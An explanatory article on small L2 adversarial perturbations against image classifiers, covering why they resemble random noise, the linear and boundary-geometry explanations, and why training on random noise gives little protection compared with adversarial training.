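# Why small L2 adversarial perturbations look like random noise, and whether training on noise protects against them

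## What an L2 perturbation is and what it means to look like noise

An adversarial example is an input with a change computed to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Photographs are the best-studied case. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that a neural network that labels a picture correctly will often mislabel it after a change too faint for a person to notice. They searched for the smallest such change, measuring size by the L2 norm, which is the length of the change pictured as an arrow in space. The change usually looks like faint static when amplified enough to see.

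Why do these perturbations look like noise, and what does that tell us about the features (the patterns in the pixels) a network bases its answers on? Since they look like noise, does training the network on noisy pictures protect it against them?

### Images, classifiers and gradients

A digital picture is a list of numbers. Under the common convention used in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), each pixel has one number if the picture is grey and three if it is in colour, and each number lies between 0 and 1. The length of this list, d, is the dimension. Pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, have 32 by 32 pixels, so d = 3,072. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528. Each picture is a point in a d-dimensional space, and a perturbation r is an arrow from the picture x to a nearby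 point x + r.

A classifier computes one score per class from these numbers and returns the class with the highest score. The decision boundary between two classes is the surface where their scores are equal. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) define the minimal perturbation as the shortest r that changes the returned class. Its length is the distance from x to the nearest boundary.

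Training also uses a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The input gradient is a list of d slopes, one for each pixel value, and each slope is the rate at which the loss changes as that value rises. The gradient has the same shape as the picture, so it can be displayed as one. The procedure that computes gradients during training can also compute this one with little computation.

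### How the measure of size shapes the change

The L2 norm of the perturbation r is ‖r‖ = √(r₁² + r₂² + … + r_d²). The L∞ norm is the largest single change, max |rᵢ|, and the L0 count is the number of altered pixels.

A toy case with two pixel values shows how the choice of norm affects the perturbation. Suppose a score of 5 falls by 3 for each unit taken off the first value and by 4 for each unit taken off the second, and the answer changes when the score reaches zero. Ignoring the pixel limits of 0 and 1, the smallest change in L∞ takes 5/7, about 0.71, off both values. If only one value may change, the smallest change takes 1.25 off the second. The smallest change in L2 takes 0.6 off the first and 0.8 off the second, and has length exactly 1. The L∞ solution changes both pixels by the same amount, keeping only the signs of the slopes, while the one-pixel solution changes only the pixel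 with the steeper slope, and the L2 solution changes each pixel in proportion to its slope. The standard one-step L∞ and L2 attacks have the same forms. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Su and Zhu, 2020) gives the L∞ step as ε·sign(g) and the L2 step as ε·g/‖g‖, where g is the input gradient and ε is the permitted size.

These shapes are the most efficient, but a limit on size does not force an attacker to use them. For example, attacks limited by the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, tend to put large changes on a few values. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept the L1 limit and added a cap on each single change. In 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset, caps of at most 32/255 preserved a median of 97% of the attacks' success, while the median peak change fell by 80%. Much of the usual concentration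 was therefore unnecessary. Similarly, the minimal L2 perturbation has a specific shape, but other perturbations within a somewhat larger L2 limit may look quite different and still succeed.

An L2 perturbation of norm 0.25, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each of the 3,072 pixel values by 0.25/√3,072, or about 0.0045. An ordinary image file stores each value as one of 256 grey levels, 1/255 apart, so each value changes by roughly one level. A real perturbation is uneven, but its root-mean-square change per value is still about 0.0045. If the same norm were concentrated in a single value, that value would change by about 64 levels.

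A change of about one grey level is enough to ruin an undefended network's accuracy. Students in Aleksander Mądry's research group published test results with their software library, *robustness*. An ordinarily trained ResNet-50, a common image network, fell from 95.25% accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 8.66% under perturbations of norm 0.25. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the ordinary network's accuracy fell from 76.13% to 3.35% at a norm of 0.5. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, that norm corresponds to an average change of about a third of a grey level, which is less than the rounding step of the file format. Carlini and Wagner report fooling an ImageNet network in one case by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

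This is why researchers magnify perturbations in published figures. Szegedy and colleagues multiplied their differences by 10, shifted them to mid-grey and clipped values outside the range. Shirian and colleagues multiplied theirs by 16. The "static" in such a figure looks the way it does partly because of how the researchers chose to render it.

### The smallest change that fools a linear classifier

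For a linear classifier one can write the minimal L2 perturbation down exactly. Let f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per pixel value, w·x is the sum of the products, and the sign of f(x) gives the class. To reach the boundary, r must satisfy w·(x + r) + b = 0, which means w·r = −f(x). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that |w·r| is at most ‖w‖‖r‖, with equality only when r points along w or directly against it. No r shorter than |f(x)|/‖w‖ can therefore reach the boundary, and exactly one vector of that length does:

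r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖²

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) derive this formula in *DeepFool* as the projection of x onto the boundary. In practice, they lengthen the perturbation by 2% so that it crosses the boundary rather than just reaching it.

In the formula, the image x affects only the perturbation's strength and sign, through the number f(x). The pattern is the weights w for every image, so it looks like noise to a person exactly when the weights do.

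A perturbation can look like noise even when the model it fools works well. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. They used the L∞ norm, for which the best perturbation follows the sign of each weight. A perturbation of 0.25 per pixel raised the error to 99%. The researchers judged from a figure that a human observer would not readily connect the pattern with 3s and 7s, but they did not test this with a panel of viewers. An L2 perturbation might also show more of a shape, because it would keep the relative sizes of the weights, which taking signs discards.

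With more than two classes, w is the weights of the nearest rival class minus those of the current one. A network has no single w, so the DeepFool algorithm replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, steps to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. The method is greedy and isn't guaranteed to find the shortest perturbation, but on GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, the perturbations it found averaged only 0.19% of the length of the image vector.

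The minimal perturbation r of a network is exactly parallel to the gradient of f at the point where r meets the boundary, as *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) explains. Otherwise, part of r would run along the boundary, and r could be shortened. With two classes, the gradient of the loss is a rescaled gradient of f, so the perturbation looks like the input gradient at the boundary, which can differ from the gradient at the original image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are markedly less linear along the direction of a one-step attack than along a random direction. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) likewise found that larger perturbations agreed less with the gradient at the image. For networks, then, the perturbation only approximately matches the input gradient at the original image, and the match is better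 for short perturbations than for long ones.

### Three meanings of "like noise"

People conflate three claims when they call a perturbation noise-like. The first, about appearance, is that a viewer sees static and no object at some magnification. The second, about statistics, is that the numbers in r average zero, neighbouring values are uncorrelated, and nothing in them predicts the image or its class. A computer can test all of this without a viewer. The third, about effect, is that the model responds to r about as it would to a random vector of equal length.

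A perturbation can look like noise and pass statistical tests for noise, yet affect a classifier very differently from random noise. Suppose a linear classifier's weight vector w comes from a random number generator. The minimal perturbation r is a scaled copy of w, so it looks like static and passes any statistical test that doesn't use w. But it is also the most damaging vector of its length. It moves the score by ‖r‖‖w‖, whereas a fresh random vector of the same length typically moves it by about ‖r‖‖w‖/√d, which is 55 times less on CIFAR-10. Fawzi and colleagues extend this ratio to networks whose boundaries curve gently. Appearance and statistics can also differ, since a weak pattern spread over thousands of pixel values may be invisible to the eye but still produce a clear correlation.

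Real networks show something similar. Mądry and colleagues attacked the same pictures from many random starting points. The resulting perturbations were about as far apart as random points in the permitted region, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. Yet the loss at these points, and even along the straight lines between them, was considerably higher than at a random point. This difference in loss is a firmer finding than the apparent randomness. The angles are weak evidence of randomness, because almost any two unrelated vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions meet at nearly 90 degrees, and the researchers did not check for correlations between neighbouring pixels.

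### PGD, adversarial training and noise training

The attack in that experiment was projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker fixes a limit ε and starts from a random perturbation δ within it. Each step moves δ a short distance α in the direction that raises the loss, then projects it back if it exceeds the limit. In L2, a step is δ + α·g/‖g‖, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and the projection shrinks δ to length ε. Mądry and colleagues used the L∞ version when they trained on CIFAR-10, with seven steps of 2/255 and a limit of 8/255. PGD searches for the highest loss within a fixed length, so its output is usually longer than the minimal perturbation. Accuracy under PGD alone can overstate a model's robustness, so RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses a standard ensemble called AutoAttack, which includes both attacks that need the network's gradients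 and attacks that need only its outputs.

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. For each batch of pictures the trainer runs PGD against the current network, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed pictures with their correct labels. In symbols, it seeks weights θ that minimise the average over the data of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where y is the correct label, L is the loss and the maximum runs over all δ within the limit. The strength of the inner attack matters. When Mądry and colleagues trained against a one-step attack with a large limit, the network learned to resist that attack and had no robustness to PGD. The L2 results from MadryLab, all for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, show what the full method buys:

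| Norm of the attack | Average change in grey levels | Ordinary training | Trained at 0.25 | Trained at 0.5 | Trained at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 95.25% | 92.77% | 90.83% | 81.62% |
| 0.25 | 1.2 | 8.66% | 81.21% | 82.34% | 75.53% |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.28% | 62.30% | 70.17% | 68.63% |
| 1.0 | 4.6 | 0.00% | 21.18% | 40.47% | 52.72% |

The protection is large but incomplete, and it lowers accuracy on clean pictures. Later work has improved the figures, but the loss remains. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected the 20 robust models that RobustBench lists for CIFAR-10 at an L2 limit of 0.5. Their accuracy averages 76.36% under attack and 91.79% on clean pictures, where they score 3.5 points below ordinary models of matching or closely related design. At the L∞ limit of 8/255, RobustBench lists accuracy under attack as 44.04% for the 2017 model of Mądry's group and 73.71% for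 the current leader.

Noise training takes much less computation than adversarial training. The trainer adds fresh random noise to every picture, usually Gaussian with standard deviation σ per pixel value, and trains on the correct labels. This minimises the average loss over the noise, whereas adversarial training minimises the maximum loss over a set of perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues expected little from noise training because the dot product of zero-mean noise with any fixed vector is zero on average. Many noisy copies are therefore no harder to classify than the original, and some are easier. They described adversarial training as a search among the noisy inputs for the few that are very hard to classify.

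Noise with σ = 0.1 has an L2 norm of about 5.5 on a CIFAR-10 picture, which is 22 times the norm of an adversarial perturbation that defeats an ordinary network (0.25). But the noise typically moves the picture by only 0.1 along any one direction fixed in advance, including the attacker's.

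## The first comparisons with random noise, 2013 and 2014

Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial perturbations with random noise in the paper that introduced them. Most of their measurements used MNIST, a standard collection of 28 by 28 pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, so d = 784.

For each picture x, Szegedy and colleagues picked a wrong label l and looked for the shortest perturbation r that made the network label x + r as l, with every pixel value kept between 0 and 1. This is hard to solve exactly for a network, so they instead minimised c‖r‖ + L(x + r, l), where the loss L falls as the network's answer moves towards l and the constant c sets how much the length of r counts. They repeated the minimisation for different values of c. This method would find the shortest r if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped), but for a network it finds a short perturbation that works,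 and a shorter one may exist.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reported perturbation size as the root-mean-square change per pixel, which on MNIST is the L2 norm divided by √784 = 28. Adversarial perturbations of about 0.06, or an L2 norm of about 1.7, reduced accuracy to zero. Gaussian noise with σ = 1 has an L2 norm of about 28 and left the digits hardly readable, but 51% were still classified correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing.

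Weaker noise had almost no effect. The table gives the errors on training images for six classifiers. Each classifier gets every image wrong when the perturbations computed for it are added.

| Classifier | Size of computed change | Error, no noise | Error, noise of 0.1 | Error, noise of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak penalty on large weights | 0.062 | 6.7% | 5.0% | 15.6% |
| Linear, medium penalty | 0.1 | 10% | 10.1% | 11.3% |
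| Linear, strong penalty | 0.14 | 21.2% | 18.3% | 22.7% |
| Network, two layers of 100 units | 0.058 | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Network, two layers of 200 units | 0.065 | 0% | 0% | 4.3% |
| Classifier on autoencoder features | 0.086 | 0.57% | 0.8% | 3.1% |

Noise added little to the errors that the linear classifiers already made on clean images. For the network with 100 units per layer, noise five times as long as the computed perturbation caused only 5% errors.

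The contrast is at least as strong in larger networks. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) attacked a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each image, all about ten times as long as the successful attack. For 97.5% of the images they attacked successfully, none of the 2,000 changed the label.

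### Rare pockets, and perturbations that transfer

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples sit in "pockets" of very low probability, which random sampling around a picture would hardly ever hit. They compared these pockets to the rational numbers, which take up no length on the number line even though every point has one arbitrarily close to it. On this view, a test set would almost never contain an adversarial example, even though nearly every test picture has one nearby. They offered this as a possible explanation and said they did not know how often such examples occur.

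Their own transfer experiments suggest that the perturbations have more structure than this picture implies. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves, trained networks on each, and tested whether perturbations computed against one network fooled another. Perturbations of size about 0.06, computed against two networks trained on the first half, raised the error of a network trained on the second half from 2.1% on clean test images to 5.9% and 5.1%. Gaussian noise of the same size raised it to 2.4%. When they increased the size of the perturbations to 0.1, the errors rose to 43% and 22%, compared with 2.7% for noise.

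A vector unrelated to the second network should cause about as many errors as noise. These perturbations caused far more, so they must reflect something that both networks learned from different sets of digits. The effect is modest at the minimal length but rises sharply when the perturbations are lengthened, which suggests that many of them pointed roughly toward the second network's boundary but were too short to reach it.

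Two groups tested the pockets idea by adding noise to pictures that were already adversarial. If the pockets were tiny, a little noise would move a picture out of them. Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that Gaussian noise could not bring accuracy on adversarial MNIST digits back to its clean level, and concluded that the blind spots were relatively large. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers and tested 100 noisy copies of each image at every noise level. They needed noise considerably stronger than the original perturbation to get all the copies out of the wrong class.

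Random noise can fail to find errors even when they fill a large region. Suppose the decision boundary is a flat surface at a distance of 1.7 from a digit. Every point in the enormous region beyond it is misclassified, but a random vector of length 1.7 typically covers only 1/28 of the distance to the boundary. Random perturbations rarely cause errors because so few directions point almost straight at the boundary.

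Tabacof and Valle also looked at the pixel differences and saw no obvious form in them, apart from a faint suggestion on MNIST of erasing and rewriting the digit. But the values did not follow a Gaussian distribution, because a few pixels changed far more than the rest. The perturbations' excess kurtosis, a measure of how much of the variation comes from extreme values, averaged between 6.5 and 17.6, while Gaussian noise has an excess kurtosis of zero.

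### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues rejected the pockets explanation in favour of a simpler one. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most ε, the perturbation that increases a linear score w·x the most is ε·sign(w). It raises the score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm of the weights. For an input with d pixels and weights of average magnitude m, this increase equals εmd, so it grows with the number of pixels even though the change to each pixel stays the same. They concluded that a linear model can have adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions, without the extreme nonlinearity that earlier explanations had assumed.

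Their classifier of 3s and 7s was the clearest demonstration. It is a logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability, so the sign pattern is exactly the worst perturbation for the given ε. The pattern looks unrelated to either digit, but the weights that produce it classified 98.4% of the digits correctly, so they held information about 3s and 7s in a form that people do not recognise.

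The linear account also explains transfer. If different models trained on the same task learn similar weights, a perturbation aligned with one model's weights will be partly aligned with another's. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with a deep maxout network, whose units each return the largest of several linear functions. They gave its adversarial examples to a linear classifier and to a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds to the distance from stored points and so behaves much less linearly. When the linear classifier and the maxout network both misclassified an example, they gave it the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network and the maxout network, the figure was 54.3%. Earlier measurements by Szegedy and colleagues are also consistent with this account. Perturbations of size 0.1 computed for their linear classifier with the medium penalty fooled the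 network with 100 units per layer on 35.9% of images, while noise of the same size fooled it on none.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve maxout networks from different random starts and averaged them, which should cancel the effect of perturbations that depend on the quirks of one training run. The group still had an error of 91.1% on perturbations aimed at the whole group and 87.9% on perturbations aimed at only one member.

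### The first tests of training on noise

Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on MNIST with two kinds of random noise, as controls for adversarial training. In one, they added either +ε or −ε to each pixel at random, and in the other, they added a random value between −ε and +ε. They then attacked the networks with one gradient-sign step at ε = 0.25.

| Training | Error on computed examples |
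|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% |
| Random +ε or −ε on each pixel | 86.2% |
| Uniform noise between −ε and +ε | 90.4% |
| Adversarial, one gradient-sign step | 17.9% |

Neither kind of noise made much difference, and the paper reported no repeated runs that would show whether a three-point gap could be due to chance. The 17.9% figure probably overstates how well adversarial training protects a network, because the test used the same one-step attack as the training. Networks trained this way can still have no resistance to PGD.

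A calculation for a linear score with weights w explains why noise fails. Random signs of size ε add terms to the score that mostly cancel, so they typically shift it by about ε‖w‖₂. The attacker's terms all have the same sign and add up to ε‖w‖₁. The ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ is at most √d, which is 28 on MNIST, and reaches that maximum when all weights have equal magnitude. If that magnitude is 0.05 and ε = 0.25, the attacker shifts the score by 9.8, while random signs typically shift it by 0.35. If the weights follow a normal distribution, the ratio is about 22. Uniform noise is weaker than random signs by a further factor of √3.

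If noise training works so well that a digit's score stays on the correct side unless the noise has three times its typical effect, the classifier gets only about one noisy copy in 740 wrong, and training has little error left to correct. But with equal weights, an attacker needs only 3/28 of ε, about a ninth, to push the same digit over the boundary. More samples hardly help, because the chance that random signs produce even half the shift an attacker gets from the full ε is below one in 10⁴², too small for any realistic training run to include such an example.

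Goodfellow and colleagues saw a similar gap with images of pure noise. An ordinary maxout network assigned 98% of Gaussian noise images to some digit with a probability above one half. They could train a network to stop doing this completely, but a single gradient-sign step from a noise image still made it classify the result as a digit.

All of these attacks limited the largest change per pixel, so the controls are L∞ tests. They might also miss a defence that lengthened the minimal L2 perturbation by a tenth, or even doubled it, because the attacks made such large changes. A change of 0.25 in each of 784 pixels has an L2 norm of 7, about four times that of the minimal perturbations that Szegedy and colleagues found for their networks.

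In the same month, Gu and Rigazio ran a test that could detect such a gain. They trained a network with two layers of 200 units on MNIST with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1, and computed L2 perturbations in nearly the same way as Szegedy and colleagues. Noise on the input raised the average distortion needed to fool the network from 0.087 to 0.095, a gain of 9%. With noise on the hidden layers as well, it rose to 0.099, 14% above the original. The perturbations were still small, and errors on clean digits increased slightly.

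Gu and Rigazio also trained a separate network, a denoising autoencoder, to remove Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1 from images of digits, and placed it in front of the classifier. On perturbations computed beforehand, it cut the error rates of two simple networks from 99.9% to about 5%. But when they computed new perturbations against the autoencoder and classifier together, they needed even less distortion than for the classifier alone. Success against old perturbations is therefore poor evidence of protection, because an attacker can compute new ones.

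A later L2 test on CIFAR-10 was less favorable to noise training. Sutton and colleagues trained small networks to tell apart pairs of classes, with and without uniform noise of up to 0.1 on each pixel value. They attacked along the gradient and recorded the shortest successful step. Across the nine pairs they reported for noise training, the attack succeeded on a median of 90% of test images for ordinary networks and 95% for noise-trained ones, and the average successful perturbation was shorter after noise training in every pair. These results give no sign of protection, but they do not establish that noise did harm, because the averages cover only successful attacks and a single gradient direction may miss the shortest route. The noise vector had a length of about 3.2, several times that of the attacks, but it typically moved the image by only 0.06 along any one fixed direction. Stronger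 noise somewhat increased the average length of the attacks and greatly reduced accuracy. Other groups later found that noise training can help against L2 attacks when the strength of the noise suits the attack.

### How linear networks are near a picture

The explanation by Goodfellow and colleagues assumes that a network behaves roughly like a linear function between a picture and its adversarial version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* tested this directly. Networks built from rectified linear units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, consist of many linear pieces. The paper's algorithm finds every point where a straight line through image space passes from one piece to the next. Lines towards one-step adversarial examples crossed many pieces. On one of the two datasets tested, they crossed a median of 1.36 times as many per unit of length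 as lines in random directions. Along the lines towards adversarial examples, the gradient differed from its value at the original picture by more than 250% on average.

This rules out the strict version of the claim, in which a picture and its adversarial version lie on the same linear piece. According to the paper, though, the linear account only needs the gradient to stay reasonably constant. The 250% figure also counts against this weaker version, but less decisively than it seems. It measures change in the whole gradient, which has thousands of components, while an attack's success depends only on the slope along the line from the picture to its adversarial version. The gradient can change a great deal in other directions without affecting that slope.

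*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) makes the weaker condition precise with a proof about untrained networks. The networks are convolutional, with random weights and one output score whose sign gives the class. With high probability, the score at a given picture is at most some constant a in absolute value, the gradient there has a length of at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. Moving the picture that far against the gradient lowers the score by at least (2a/C)·(2C/3) = 4a/3. A positive score was at most a, so its sign flips. A negative score flips in the same way when the picture moves along the gradient. The perturbation therefore works even if the gradient changes by up to C/3. The proof does not cover trained networks, whose gradients can change much faster.

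*How Local Is Local Enough?* (Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly the linear prediction fails in trained image encoders, the networks that turn a picture into a list of features for a classifier. In random directions, the median change at which the features departed from the prediction by more than 10% was 0.05 to 0.31 grey levels, depending on the encoder. In the most sensitive direction, they departed even sooner. The linear prediction says that a tiny step in that direction moves the features 130 to 220 times as far as a random step of the same length. But at about one grey level, the features had typically moved less than a fifth as far as predicted, so the linear prediction greatly overstates the difference between the two directions for changes of that size.

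The predictions were much more accurate about the direction of the effect than about its size. Szymkowiak and colleagues examined a method that takes a gradient-sign step of 0.357 grey levels to raise a classifier's confidence. The confidence changed in the predicted direction in at least 97.8% of images, but the median change was only 31% to 64% of the predicted amount. They also took the first step of DeepFool, which would change every label if the network were linear. That step changed only 8.5% to 39.4% of the labels, although the gap between the two class scores typically closed by 66% to 94% of the predicted amount. This explains why attackers benefit from taking several steps and recomputing the gradient after each one.

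A different objection is that some linear image classifiers have no adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin (2016) argued this in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, as *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) recounts, and proposed instead that the decision boundary tilts towards the images. To see how a linear classifier can have no adversarial examples, suppose every pixel is 0.25 in one class and 0.75 in the other, and all pixels have equal weight. An attacker must then change each pixel by 0.25, however many pixels there are, because the difference between the classes adds up over the pixels just as the perturbation does. High dimension is therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples, and the weights must also respond strongly to patterns in which the classes differ only a little.

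The comparison with random noise requires even less linearity than the attack does. It depends mainly on the shape of the boundary, and the network's scores may rise and fall unevenly on the way there. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) reproduces plots of a CIFAR-10 network's boundary around many randomly chosen pictures. Each plot shows the plane spanned by the gradient direction and one random direction, and the boundary is close to a straight line within the plotted range. Where the boundary is this flat in most directions, a random perturbation must be far longer than the computed one to reach the boundary.

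## How much further random noise must go

For a given picture, Fawzi and colleagues compared the minimal perturbation r*, which runs straight to the nearest boundary, with the shortest perturbation that changes the label along a randomly chosen direction. If the boundary is flat, the random one is typically about √d times as long. They also covered intermediate cases, where an attacker can choose a direction but only from a limited set.

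### Where the factor √d comes from

Let v be a vector of length 1 that points in a random direction in d-dimensional space. The squares of its d components add up to 1. No axis is special, so each square averages 1/d, and a typical component has a size of about 1/√d. The choice of axes is arbitrary, so this is also the typical size of v's component along any direction u fixed in advance.

That component is the cosine of the angle between v and u. On CIFAR-10 it is about 1/√3,072 = 0.018, so the angle is within roughly one degree of 90. For a 224 by 224 colour picture, the angle is typically within 0.15 degrees of 90. A random vector is therefore almost perpendicular to any given direction, including the attacker's.

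Now let u be the direction of r*, which meets a flat boundary at a right angle. Moving the picture a distance t along v brings it closer to the boundary by only t|v·u|, if v points towards the boundary at all (otherwise use −v). The picture reaches the boundary when

t = ‖r*‖ / |v·u| ≈ √d ‖r*‖

The factor √d is 28 for MNIST, 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for a 224 by 224 colour picture. Noise of length √d‖r*‖ spread over d pixel values has a root-mean-square change of ‖r*‖ per value, because the √d cancels. So if the minimal perturbation of a CIFAR-10 picture has a norm of 0.25, random noise must change each value by about 0.25, or 64 grey levels, while the attack changes each value by about one grey level.

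The length needed to cross the boundary varies a lot around this typical value, depending on the direction of the noise. In high dimensions v·u is close to normally distributed, so a noise vector of length √d‖r*‖ crosses a flat boundary about 16% of the time. At half that length the chance is 2.3%, and at a fifth of that length it is less than one in three million.

### An attacker with a limited choice of directions

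Fawzi and colleagues called the intermediate case semi-random noise. The attacker can use any combination of m random directions, which span a random subspace of dimension m. This is random noise when m = 1 and an unrestricted attack when m = d.

The earlier argument applies with m components instead of one. A random m-dimensional subspace captures about m/d of the squared length of any fixed vector. The attacker does best by moving along the projection of u onto the subspace, and a unit step in that direction has a component of about √(m/d) along u. The perturbation must therefore be about √(d/m) times as long as r*.

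Because of the square root, an attacker who can use even a small fraction of the directions needs a much shorter perturbation. When m is 1% of d, the perturbation needs to be only 10 times the minimal length. For a 224 by 224 picture, this means that with about 1,500 random directions out of 150,528, the factor falls from 388 to 10.

For linear classifiers they proved bounds on the shortest perturbation r_S in the subspace:

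√ζ₁ · √(d/m) · ‖r*‖ ≤ ‖r_S‖ ≤ √ζ₂ · √(d/m) · ‖r*‖

These bounds hold with probability above 1 − 2(L + 1)δ, where L is the number of classes and δ is a small number we can choose. The factors ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend on m and δ but not on d. At δ = 0.05 and m of 250 or more, both lie between 0.8 and 1.3. At the same δ, the bounds for a single random direction are loose, allowing anything from 0.3 to 33 times √d‖r*‖. Some of that looseness is unavoidable, because a random direction can be almost parallel to the boundary.

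### How flat the boundary must be

A network's boundary can curve away from the flat surface that touches it at the nearest point. This curvature matters more for random noise than for an attack, because noise moves much farther sideways before it reaches the boundary. If the boundary is part of a sphere of radius R, then at a sideways distance s it is about s²/(2R) away from the flat surface. A semi-random perturbation moves sideways by about √(d/m)‖r*‖, so the gap is about (d/m)‖r*‖²/(2R). The estimate that assumes a flat boundary is accurate only if this gap is small compared with ‖r*‖, which requires R to be much larger than (d/m)‖r*‖/2.

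The theorem for nonlinear classifiers has a condition of the same form. To define the curvature κ of the boundary between two classes, Fawzi and colleagues fit the largest possible ball against each boundary point, on each side, without crossing the boundary. They take the smallest of these radii over the whole boundary, and κ is 1 divided by it. The condition is

κ ‖rᵏ‖ ≤ (0.2/ζ₂) · (m/d)

where rᵏ is the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary with class k. It must hold for every rival class whose boundary is close enough to matter. The length of r_S then stays within the same bounds as for a linear classifier, widened by factors of 0.875 below and 1.45 above.

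This condition is demanding. With m at 1% of d and ζ₂ near 1, the boundary's tightest bend must have a radius at least 500 times the distance to the boundary. For a single random direction on CIFAR-10, the radius must be more than 15,000 times that distance, and ζ₂, which is large when m = 1, raises the requirement further. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, so a boundary that doesn't meet it may still follow the √(d/m) law.

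Fawzi and colleagues could not measure κ directly in so many dimensions, so they plotted two-dimensional slices through the boundary, each containing r* and one random direction. The boundary was nearly straight except where the boundaries of two rival classes met, an exception the theorem allows. For one of the three classifiers they plotted, the curvature in the slices was low enough to meet the condition with m as small as a thousandth of d. This support is only indirect, because a two-dimensional slice can miss bends in other directions.

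### Measured and predicted lengths

Fawzi and colleagues tested the prediction directly by measuring perturbation lengths for 1,000 pictures per network. For each picture, they drew a random subspace, searched for the shortest perturbation inside it with a method similar to DeepFool, and divided its length by that of the minimal perturbation. The table gives this ratio divided by the predicted √(d/m), so 1.00 means perfect agreement. LeNet is a small convolutional network, and VGG-F and VGG-19 are larger ones trained on ImageNet.

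| Network | m/d = 1/4 (predicted factor 2) | 1/16 (4) | 1/36 (6) | 1/64 (8) | 1/100 (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.03 ± 0.20 | 1.01 ± 0.26 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.04 ± 0.10 | 1.06 ± 0.14 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.03 ± 0.04 | 1.03 ± 0.05 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.05 | 1.03 ± 0.06 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

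The averages are all within 10% of the prediction. But on ImageNet with m at 1% of d, the measured standard deviations are 0.06 and 0.08, while a perfectly flat boundary would give about 0.02, so the boundary is probably not equally flat around every picture. The table also covers only factors up to 10, far below the 388 for a single random direction.

Fawzi and colleagues got VGG-F to classify a photograph of a cauliflower as an artichoke by adding the minimal perturbation, random noise, or a perturbation chosen from combinations of ten random directions. The random noise had to be several hundred times as long as the minimal perturbation and was plainly visible. The chosen combination was much harder to see and is predicted to be about 120 times as long as the minimal perturbation.

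Sutton and colleagues tested purely random directions on many more pictures. Noise up to ten times as long as the attack changed the label of only 2.5% of pictures for their ImageNet ResNet-50 and 1.4% for a VGG-19. It changed 57% of labels on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing, d = 784) and 41% on CIFAR-10. Noise at the same multiple of the attack's length therefore changed far fewer labels on ImageNet, which has the highest dimension, as the √d law predicts.

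The percentages themselves fit less well. If every boundary were flat and every attack as short as possible, about 99% of the Fashion-MNIST pictures and almost none of the CIFAR-10 pictures would have changed label. Sutton and colleagues used gradient attacks, some of which were probably longer than the minimal perturbation. Attacks about 1.6 times the minimal length would explain why more CIFAR-10 pictures changed label than predicted. Longer attacks would not explain why fewer Fashion-MNIST pictures did, but the boundary may bend away from those pictures at such distances.

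### Hiding words in a picture

The √(d/m) law assumes a random subspace, but an attacker can choose one with a visible pattern. Fawzi and colleagues built a subspace from copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", placed in a picture at random positions and sizes. The perturbation had to be a sum of these copies at various intensities. Here d/m was 228, so a perturbation from a random subspace of the same dimension would have to be about √228 ≈ 15 times the minimal length. The best combination of words changed the network's answer to "pineapple", and the altered picture looked the same as the original.

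A perturbation can therefore be too faint to see and still form readable words when amplified. In a 224 by 224 picture, a minimal perturbation of norm 0.5 averages about a third of a grey level per value. A perturbation made of words, at fifteen times that norm, averages about 5 grey levels, while purely random noise would need about 128.

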